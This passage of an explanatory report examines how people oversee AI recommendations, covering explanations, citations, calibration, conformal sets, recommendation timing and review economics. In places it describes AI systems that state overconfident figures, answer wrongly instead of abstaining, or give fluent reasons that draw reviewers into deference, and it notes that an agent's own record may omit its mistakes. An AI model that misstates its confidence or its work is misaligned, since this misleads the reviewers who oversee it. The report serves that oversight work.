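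Most of the rise in agreement came from seeing the recommendation itself. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, evaluators who couldn't see the AI's verdict reached the same one 54 percent of the time. Those who could see it agreed about 75 percent of the time, with or without reasons. But when the AI recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were affected as much as other evaluators.

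Higher agreement with the AI could be good or bad. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarises an early version of the research, described AI that gave reasons as "particularly effective", partly because people were more likely to follow it. The researchers later compared the evaluators' decisions with in-depth expert assessments. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without, but that their decisions were no better when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only a recommendation.

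In their newest analysis, recommendations without reasons improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Evaluators who saw reasons rejected more entries that the expert panel wanted to advance, and they were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. Wrongly rejecting an entry was worse than wrongly passing one at this stage, because a weak entry that passed would still face another evaluation.

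People might check the reason for a recommendation if doing so were easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with an AI on reading comprehension. They could check its work by reading the passage themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both took the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. Help for a reviewer should therefore make checking for errors much less work than doing the task again.

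### Pointing to the page

The Los Angeles assistant tries to reduce this effort. For each requirement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model picks out relevant quotes and tables from the retrieved pages. Text-matching software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. This rules out made-up passages, but those that remain may still be irrelevant or incomplete. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation citing the remaining passages, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

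The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students. Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases. All the students had the same files, checklist and time limit, but only one randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. The researchers took the majority view of three trained annotators as the correct answer. Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88 percent for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Students with the assistant also took 26 percent less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

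The assistant helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, errors about the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62 percent. Verifying the chain of title, the series of sales through which the debt reached its current owner, required students to reason about the documents as well as find them. On that task, the improvements in accuracy and speed were small enough to be due to chance.

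The published figures also show that the students became more accurate mainly because they stopped reporting defects that weren't there. Across all seven requirements, they caught about 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it, which accounts for only about a tenth of the gain in accuracy. This makes sense because software can point to evidence that a tired reader has overlooked. When the assistant reports that something is missing, it has no evidence to point to, so the student has to search the file to be sure.

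Most of the improvement therefore helped companies with valid claims. Debtors gained mainly from one requirement, that a company must not request more than it sought in its complaint. Students caught 17 of 18 violations with the assistant and 11 without it. Both amounts are in the file, so a reviewer who sees them side by side only needs to compare them. Of the 11 claims that should have failed outright, students rejected 9 with the assistant and 8 without it.

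The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students avoided. Together, the students and the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is still better than in the many experiments where adding a person made a good AI worse.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations, because no group saw recommendations without citations. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, gives some reason to think the citations helped. AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The students in the newer experiment were new to debt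 cases, had more time than court staff and used the assistant for only a few hours. Staff who use it for months may come to trust it too much or too little, and the researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

An explanation can also help a reviewer find an error if it directs her to the evidence. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. One version of their AI showed which signals had most influenced it around each suspected disruption. When the specialists used this version to check their work after marking the disruptions themselves, their median performance was about 30 percent better than with an AI that gave no explanation, although the check took extra time. The size of the benefit is uncertain because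 only eight specialists took part.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses auditing after the fact as one of the practices for overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A reviewer who audits an agent needs records that the agent did not write, because its own account may leave out the mistake she is looking for.

### When no document can settle the matter

Some recommendations are predictions. A benefits file cannot prove that a claimant will be dishonest, and a patient with a 70 percent risk of a complication may never develop it even if the estimate was sound. A reviewer can still check the facts behind the prediction and look for facts that the model lacked. To judge the prediction itself, she needs information about the system, above all how often similar predictions have come true. A confidence score can also help if it is accurate.

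Recommendations on matters of judgment are harder to check because there may be no later outcome to compare them with. The researchers who worked with MIT Solve used four experts' opinions as the standard, but an unconventional idea can be good even if all four dislike it. Reasons given with a recommendation influenced evaluators most on subjective criteria, where evaluators had little to check the reasons against. On objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to override it, especially when it came with reasons. They may have used the reasons as leads to check, though people who already disagreed may have clicked more.

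Making errors easy to find therefore solves only part of the problem. If an AI recommends rejecting a project because it has no working prototype and isn't promising, the software can link the claim about the prototype to the relevant page of the application. But the reviewer will find it just as hard to judge whether the project is promising, and a fluent argument for one answer only makes that judgment seem easier. The evidence from MIT Solve suggests that a deployer would do better to leave that argument out. Okoone reports that the researchers also suggest giving reasons both for and against, but they haven't tested this yet.

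Explanations may help experts differently, by making them better at judging when they are right. In the August 2026 study of medical diagnosis, explanations written by a language model had this effect on physicians but did not significantly improve their accuracy, according to DHInsights. A doctor who realises she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. A caseworker could call the claimant, if her job allows time for the call and lets her hold the decision until she has an answer.

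## How should the reviewer be shown how uncertain the AI is?

Showing a reviewer how uncertain an AI system is helps only if the system reports more uncertainty for the recommendations it gets wrong. A court attorney with four minutes per file could then spend that time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that communicating uncertainty may be necessary for effective oversight, but in several experiments people responded to a confidence score or hedged wording without making better decisions.

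### What a confidence score can express

Suppose an AI system rates a benefit claim as 70 percent likely to be fraudulent. Some of the doubt comes from noise in the case, since two claimants can have identical records when only one of them is lying. More training would not let the system tell them apart from those records. A confidence score can express this kind of doubt, because a score of 70 percent means roughly that 70 percent of past claims with similar records were fraudulent.

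A score can also be uncertain because the training data included few similar cases. If the system learned from only five claims by fishermen, a score of 70 percent for a fisherman is little more than a guess, while the same score for an office cleaner may be based on 10,000 claims. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell the difference. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several versions of the model on different samples of the data and measuring how much their scores differ. The reviewer could then see a wide range of scores for the fisherman and a narrow one for the cleaner.

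The score can also be high but meaningless when a case is unlike anything in the developer's tests, perhaps because the benefit rules have changed or the claimant has a new kind of payslip. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a language model's assessment of its own answers can be informative on familiar kinds of material but get worse on unfamiliar ones. A separate check that compares each new case with the training data would give the reviewer a better warning.

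Finally, the system may predict the wrong thing. If DWP's staff wrongly refused many honest claimants of one kind, a model trained on those refusals could predict refusals very accurately and still be wrong about fraud. No confidence score can measure this uncertainty, because the score applies only to the target the developer chose. The reviewer can only learn about the problem from someone who knows what that target was.

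### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that of all outputs marked 80 percent sure, 80 percent are right. Suppose a system marks 200 outputs as 90 percent sure, and 140 of them turn out to be right. That is 70 percent, so the score overstates accuracy by 20 points. The general formula for this gap, as given by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, is

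*G* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the stated confidence in output *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive gap means that the system is overconfident.

A 20-point gap between the system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy can reverse a decision. In the debt example above, the reviewer should refuse a claim whenever the chance that it is invalid exceeds 20 percent. When the system gives a claim a 90 percent chance of being valid, she will grant it if she believes that figure, but refuse it if she knows that only 70 percent of such claims are valid.

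Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for one group. Suppose a system marks 1,000 recommendations as 80 percent sure and 800 are right. Its calibration looks perfect, but it is right in 680 of 800 cases about citizens (85 percent) and 120 of 200 cases about foreigners (60 percent). The score understates accuracy for citizens by 5 points and overstates it for foreigners by 20. A deployer can find this only by calculating the gap between the score and actual accuracy for each group separately, and small groups make that difficult. If there were just 20 foreigners and the system was right about 12 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent.

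A calibrated score can also be useless. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and marks every recommendation as 90 percent sure, its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer tell which tenth is wrong. She needs a score that is higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that separates right from wrong perfectly.

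### Percentages

The most obvious way to show uncertainty is as a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which percentages helped people perform better and judge more accurately when to trust an AI, but it also notes that people can find them hard to interpret and act on.

Results with language models are less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people to answer eight medical questions that were too hard for most lay people. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw one percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a red bar. A third saw a diagram of the AI's argument with a percentage for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

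None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The single percentage and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but did not make them agree with the AI more often. Shading the words did make them agree more often, although it was meant to show where the AI was uncertain. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the answer look safe. Unlike the other displays, the shading measured how likely the model was to choose each word, and that likelihood can be high even when the medical content is wrong.

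People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. A reviewer who relied on the diagram instead of searching could miss evidence that the AI lacked, because the percentages in the diagram came from the AI itself. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method to calculate each kind of uncertainty, so the results can't show whether the level of detail or the method made the difference.

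### Hedges

A system can also express doubt in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picked and has to rely on its message. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move.

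With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then rewrote the messages to include a precise description of the chosen piece and, on wrong moves, a hedge. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36 percent, while people still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

That is a catch rate of 64 percent and a false-override rate of 26 percent, if every refusal to accept counts as an override. Refusing a right move in a puzzle adds only one more question. In a benefits office whose system is right nine times in ten, reviewers with the same rates would correct 64 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce 234 new ones.

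The researchers also knew which moves were wrong when they placed these hedges, an advantage no real system has. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes barely better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55). It rose when the person's description was vague, as it should. But when the set contained similar, easily confused pieces, the error rate went from 19 to 50 percent and the model's uncertainty hardly changed. Hedges based on that uncertainty would therefore miss many mistakes.

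The wording of a hedge also matters. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A deployer that uses hedges should test the exact phrase on its own staff. It should also define the phrase, because one reviewer may read "probably" as 60 percent and another as 90.

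### Ranges

When the recommendation is a number, such as how many nurses a ward will need, the system can show a range around it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared forecasts shown alone, with a range, and with both a range and a record of how earlier forecasts had turned out. People felt less confident in their decisions when they saw the range, and adding the record did not significantly restore their confidence. Some earlier studies had found that ranges made people more confident.

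Lower confidence would be good if people had been too sure before. But in this study, people's confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task, so it's unclear whether the range helped. A deployer that asks its reviewers which display makes them feel surest could easily choose the wrong one.

### Sets of possible answers

A system can give the reviewer a short list of answers that probably includes the right one, instead of a single answer and a score. A method called conformal prediction produces such lists with a guarantee about how often they include the right answer.

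Suppose a hospital has 999 past cases with known diagnoses and wants the model's lists of possible diagnoses to include the right one at least 90 percent of the time. For each past case, the developer calculates a score that is higher when the model gave the right diagnosis a lower probability, for instance 1 minus that probability. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, which might be 0.85. The list for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15 percent. One patient's list might be "pneumonia" and another's "pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot".

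The guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *X* is the new case, *Y* its right answer, *C*(*X*) the list, and *α* the share of misses that the hospital will tolerate, here 10 percent. It works because the new case, if it comes from the same source as the old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 900. The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated or even sensible. A bad model just produces long lists. In tests on multiple-choice questions, *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better models needed shorter lists for the same guarantee, and that stricter guarantees made the lists longer.

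The guarantee has limits that a reviewer could easily overlook. It fails if new cases differ from the old ones, for example because the rules or the patients have changed. It is also only an average across all patients. If 95 percent of patients have common diseases and the list contains the right answer for 94 percent of them, the hospital reaches its 90 percent even if the list contains the right answer for only 14 percent of patients with rare diseases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and who is therefore exactly as accurate for each class as the list is. In tests on photographs of plants and animals, an adjusted method raised accuracy for the worst-served species and lowered it only slightly for the best-served. The effect on real people could be different.

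Sets are also awkward for decisions with only two possible answers. Suppose a system labels claims "valid" or "invalid" and lists both answers for 60 percent of them. Those lists always contain the right answer, so if the system misses 10 percent of all claims, every miss is among the 40 percent that get a single answer. One in four of those single answers is wrong, although the reviewer has heard that the system offers a 90 percent guarantee.

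*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the value of these sets for human decisions is still unclear, because we don't know how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision-maker wants to achieve. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which diagnosis on the list is most likely and which would be most dangerous to miss. The sets seem most useful when a reviewer has many possible answers to consider and knows enough herself to choose among a few.

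### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, making no recommendation when it is too unsure and leaving the reviewer to decide the case herself. This avoids the problem seen with the Greek teachers, who stayed close to the AI's wrong answers. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI's advice worsened their performance when the AI was unsure, so withholding it in those cases might have helped.

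Abstention, like hedging, helps only if the system is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. It also leaves reviewers with the hardest cases, which will need more time than average. Deployers can use uncertainty to decide which cases people review, but an abstention should never become an automatic approval or refusal because no reviewer was available.

### What language models report about themselves

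A fraud model's score comes from a calculation that its developer can test on past cases, but a confidence figure in a language model's answer, such as "90 percent sure", is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that these models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right.

The results vary greatly between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, for which lower is better. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two,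 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested a task closer to a reviewer's work. Six models answered 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each, and stated their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically reported about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. When the folder held only relevant documents, it reported at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. With only relevant documents, its answers at 90 percent confidence or above averaged 94.5 percent confidence, and 94.8 percent of them were right. When the folder also held irrelevant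 documents, the share that were right fell to 88.9 percent, while the average confidence stayed almost the same.

The automatic grader sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their wording, so these figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. Under a provisional correction, the share of the six models' wrong answers given with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72 percent to about 50 percent, which is still high.

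A developer that has measured such a gap can correct for it, for example by displaying 82 when the model outputs 98. But if nearly every answer gets a 98, nearly every answer will be displayed with an 82, and the reviewer still won't know which ones to check.

An AI's confidence scores can be much too high overall and still help distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it could probably solve and estimate its chance of solving each one. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved only 10.3 percent. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC, which measures how well the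 estimates ranked solved problems above unsolved ones, was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine successes are few, and forecasting success on a hard problem differs from judging a finished answer. Still, a reviewer could use scores like these to decide what to look at first, as long as she didn't treat them as actual probabilities.

Models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. In October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November it was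 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so Astra's rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58 percent of questions correctly, so its rate of 11 percent means it got about 5 percent of all questions wrong. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65 percent right and about 17 percent wrong. For every 100 questions, a reviewer using Opus would get about 7 more right answers than with Carbon and about 12 more wrong ones. She may prefer Opus if she can easily look up each answer, but Carbon is safer if she can't.

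The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15 percent for Argon on an earlier version of the test. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would score zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8 percent. All these questions test what a model remembers, so a deployer whose system reads case files would have to measure how often the system guesses when the file lacks the answer.

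Developers can change this behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones encourage companies to build models that attempt every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that on the earlier version of its own test, which does penalise wrong answers, the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer buying a system could likewise count a confident wrong recommendation as worse than an abstention.

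### When a high score invites acceptance

The main objection to showing confidence at all is that a high score can lead a reviewer to stop checking. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues summarise, people accepted recommendations with high scores more often than those with low scores, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when a low score prompted them to rely on their own judgement, they did no better than the AI.

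Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can lead a reviewer to miss many of the AI's errors. Suppose a system marks 900 recommendations as 95 percent sure and 100 as 60 percent sure, and both figures are accurate. It makes 45 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. A reviewer who accepts everything with a high score and corrects every mistake in the rest will miss more than half of the errors.

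A recommendation can also look certain without a score, so hiding the score doesn't remove the problem. The people who accepted 78 percent of wrong moves in the puzzle had seen only the AI's ordinary messages, with no score. If a reviewer has no information beyond what the AI used, it is reasonable for her to follow a calibrated score. The danger is greatest when she has information the AI didn't use and the score discourages her from using it.

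A deployer could warn the reviewer about doubtful cases and show nothing on the others, although she may soon come to assume that cases without a warning are safe. It could also withhold the score until she has formed her own view. A third option is to show the system's record instead of its stated confidence, so that the screen reads "of the last 200 recommendations with this score, 140 were right" rather than "90 percent sure". Rechkemmer and Yin, also cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. This suggests that reviewers would pay attention to such a record, but the deployer would still have to test whether it helps them catch more errors.

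## When should the reviewer see the recommendation, and how many cases can one person check?

A deployer can show a reviewer the recommendation before she examines the case, after she reaches her own decision, or only when it conflicts with that decision. Deciding first did not help in an experiment published in November 2026, although researchers had expected it to protect reviewers' judgment. The number of cases a reviewer can check depends on how long a proper check takes, and some deployers allow far less time than that.

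### Who looks first

It is quickest to show the recommendation when the reviewer opens the case, as with Northwell's radiologists, but what she reads first can influence how she reads the rest. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this on consumers, who saw an AI summary either before or after other users' reviews. The summary influenced their opinion of the product more when it came first, while the users' reviews had the same influence in either position. Rating a product is very different from deciding a benefit claim, but the same effect of seeing an answer early kept the Greek teachers close to a wrong mark.

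The deployer can instead hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, then let her change that decision. This takes longer, because she must first decide every case unaided, but the deployer learns what she would have decided without the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

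However, answering first did not make the physicians hard to mislead. When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent without such a citation, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. Some physicians may have found a citation convincing because they already liked the answer, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

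*From Tool to Teammate* compared giving clinicians the AI's opinion first with giving it second, in a randomised trial of diagnosis. Clinicians who got it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and clinicians who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the trial did not show that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

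An AI system can also act as a second reader. A person decides the case alone, and the software then checks the decision and alerts her only if it finds a problem. Some interviewees in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, wanted this kind of help. They worried that AI would otherwise need constant attention from clinicians, who might have to cross-check every area it highlighted on a chest X-ray.

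Professional tennis adopted a version of this arrangement in 2006. Officials call a ball in or out, a player can challenge the call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system shows where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared officials' initial calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 matches with them. It found no evidence that officials became careless because a machine might correct them.

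But the officials did start to make different mistakes. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, while for balls up to 20 mm inside, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that too. Officials seem to have favoured the mistake that was easier to correct. A caseworker who knows that software will check her refusals but not her approvals might likewise start approving doubtful claims.

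Finally, the person and the AI can decide separately, with somebody taking a second look only where they disagree. Suppose each is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 18 percent of cases and both be wrong in 1 percent. If the same things tend to mislead them, they might both be wrong in 5 percent of cases and disagree in only 10 percent. Even a perfect second look would then leave 5 percent of all decisions wrong, so a low rate of disagreement can be a sign of shared errors. This arrangement also doesn't reduce the first round of work, because the person still has to decide every case.

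### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the recommendation early can start from it and look mainly for evidence that fits. If she has already committed to a view, she should be able to treat the recommendation as one more piece of evidence. Asking her to decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer to it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

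Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether it also helps when an AI system breaks down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

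Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recording as often as they liked.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They did worse than the AI would have done alone in the first block and better in the other three, but in those three they did worse than physicians did before they saw its recommendation. Physicians' unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the experiment, so the later recordings were not simply harder.

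Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each group's catch rate was the share of its final answers that were right. That was 52 percent for physicians who answered before seeing the recommendation and 65 percent for those who saw it first. With two possible answers, 52 percent is about what guessing would achieve. Whenever a physician in the answer-first group switched to the AI's answer, she gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

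The gap between the groups is uncertain because each had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Based on the published figures, the true difference in the last block could be anything from a 2-point advantage for answering first to a 27-point disadvantage. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways across the four blocks, but was about the same overall. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that answering first didn't help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

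Only 6 of the 48 physicians, three in each group, mentioned afterwards without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, even though their unaided answers were as good as before. The mistake is understandable, because a physician who has heard that a system is 96 percent accurate would naturally conclude that she is wrong when it keeps contradicting her. Someone needed to tell the physicians that the 96 percent figure no longer applied.

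A real system would rarely go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be even harder to notice. The last block also combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't say which affected the physicians more. And a doctor who examines a real patient has more information than a recording and a few personal details.

### Warning the reviewer about particular answers

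A trial from June 2026 kept the order the same and gave physicians more information about the AI's answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and the option to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

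Physicians in the treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the treatment group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

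The heart-sound physicians had only one accuracy figure for the whole system, and it became false without their knowing. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the treatment group also had a traffic light that varied by case, which they could use to decide which cases to check more closely. This probably helped, but they received it together with the benchmark figure, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

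The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. Other language models might easily spot an error a researcher planted but miss one they would have made themselves. The light would then make the physician more confident in a wrong answer. Also, half of the recommendations in the trial were seriously wrong. In a clinic where only one in 20 is wrong, the light would have many more chances to raise a false alarm for every error it could reveal.

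### Which cases to send to a reviewer

The worked example of 1,000 cases above counts the errors that a reviewer corrects and the errors she adds. That count gives every error equal weight and leaves out the cost of her time. To choose which cases to send her, a deployer also needs to consider the loss from each error and the cost of each review. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate. Let *L* be the loss when a wrong recommendation takes effect, *L′* the loss when she overturns a right one, and *c* the cost of reviewing a case.

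Without review, the expected loss per case is (1 − *p*)*L*. With review, it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L* + *pfL′* + *c*, because some wrong recommendations still get through, she overturns some right ones, and somebody has to pay for her time. Review is worthwhile when it makes the total smaller, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)*sL* > *pfL′* + *c*

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 percent of wrong recommendations and overturns 4 percent of right ones. Either error costs 1,000, and a review costs 5. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, review saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 per case. It costs 0.95 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 38 in wrong overrides plus 5 for her time, a total of 43, so it does more harm than good. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, review saves 80 and costs 32 + 5 = 37. The break-even point is

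*p* = (*sL* − *c*)/(*sL* + *fL′*)

which is 395/440 here, or about 90 percent. This reviewer should see the cases in which the AI is less likely than that to be right.

The more harm a wrong recommendation does, the more accurate the AI must be before review stops being worthwhile. If letting a wrong recommendation through costs 4,000 instead of 1,000, perhaps because a claimant loses her home, review at 95 percent accuracy saves 80 and still costs 43. The break-even point rises to about 97 percent. A benefits office might therefore have good reason to review recommended refusals even when the AI is accurate enough for the office to accept recommended approvals without review.

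The deployer should take *p* from the AI's actual record on similar cases, and keep checking it. If a hospital's AI failed like the one in the heart-sound experiment, but the hospital still relied on a figure of 96 percent, this rule would send the reviewer no cases even as the AI became useless. Also sending her a random sample of the cases the rule doesn't select, as DWP does, would give the deployer a chance to notice. The deployer also has to measure *s* and *f* on its own staff, and both may vary with the type of case. A reviewer may catch few errors in hard cases because she finds them hard too, and few in easy cases because she no longer expects any.

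The rule compares review only with letting the AI decide alone. When the AI in the experiment was right half the time, the physicians' final answers were better than its recommendations, but the physicians would have done even better without it. If *p* is low, the deployer should consider removing the recommendation and letting the person decide.

Reviewers' time is usually limited, so a deployer may not be able to review every case that passes the test. It should then start with the cases where review has the highest expected benefit per minute. A four-minute check with an expected benefit of 48 yields 12 per minute, so it should come before a 15-minute check with an expected benefit of 90, which yields 6 per minute.

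A deployer could also ask the reviewer about only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had inexpensive language models score all of them. A human opinion is most useful on aspects where people's views vary in ways the AI's scores don't track, and where that variation affects the final decision. If the AI scores every paper one point too high, a formula can subtract the point, so no human opinion is needed.

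Human opinions on three aspects of a paper, combined with the AI's scores, predicted its average review score almost as well as human opinions on all ten. But the researchers used a language model to extract these opinions from old reviews, so no reviewer did less work. Someone who has read a paper closely enough to judge three aspects may already have done most of the reading needed to judge the other seven.

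### How much time a check takes

The number of cases one person can check is their working time divided by the time a proper check takes. The law students who used the Los Angeles assistant took 37 seconds for each of seven requirements. At that pace, a reviewer could check about 97 files in seven hours without a break. The court's staff attorneys, with four minutes for more than a dozen requirements, would have to work about twice as fast. They have more experience, but a deployer that relies on experience to make reviewers faster should time its staff and measure how many errors they catch at that speed.

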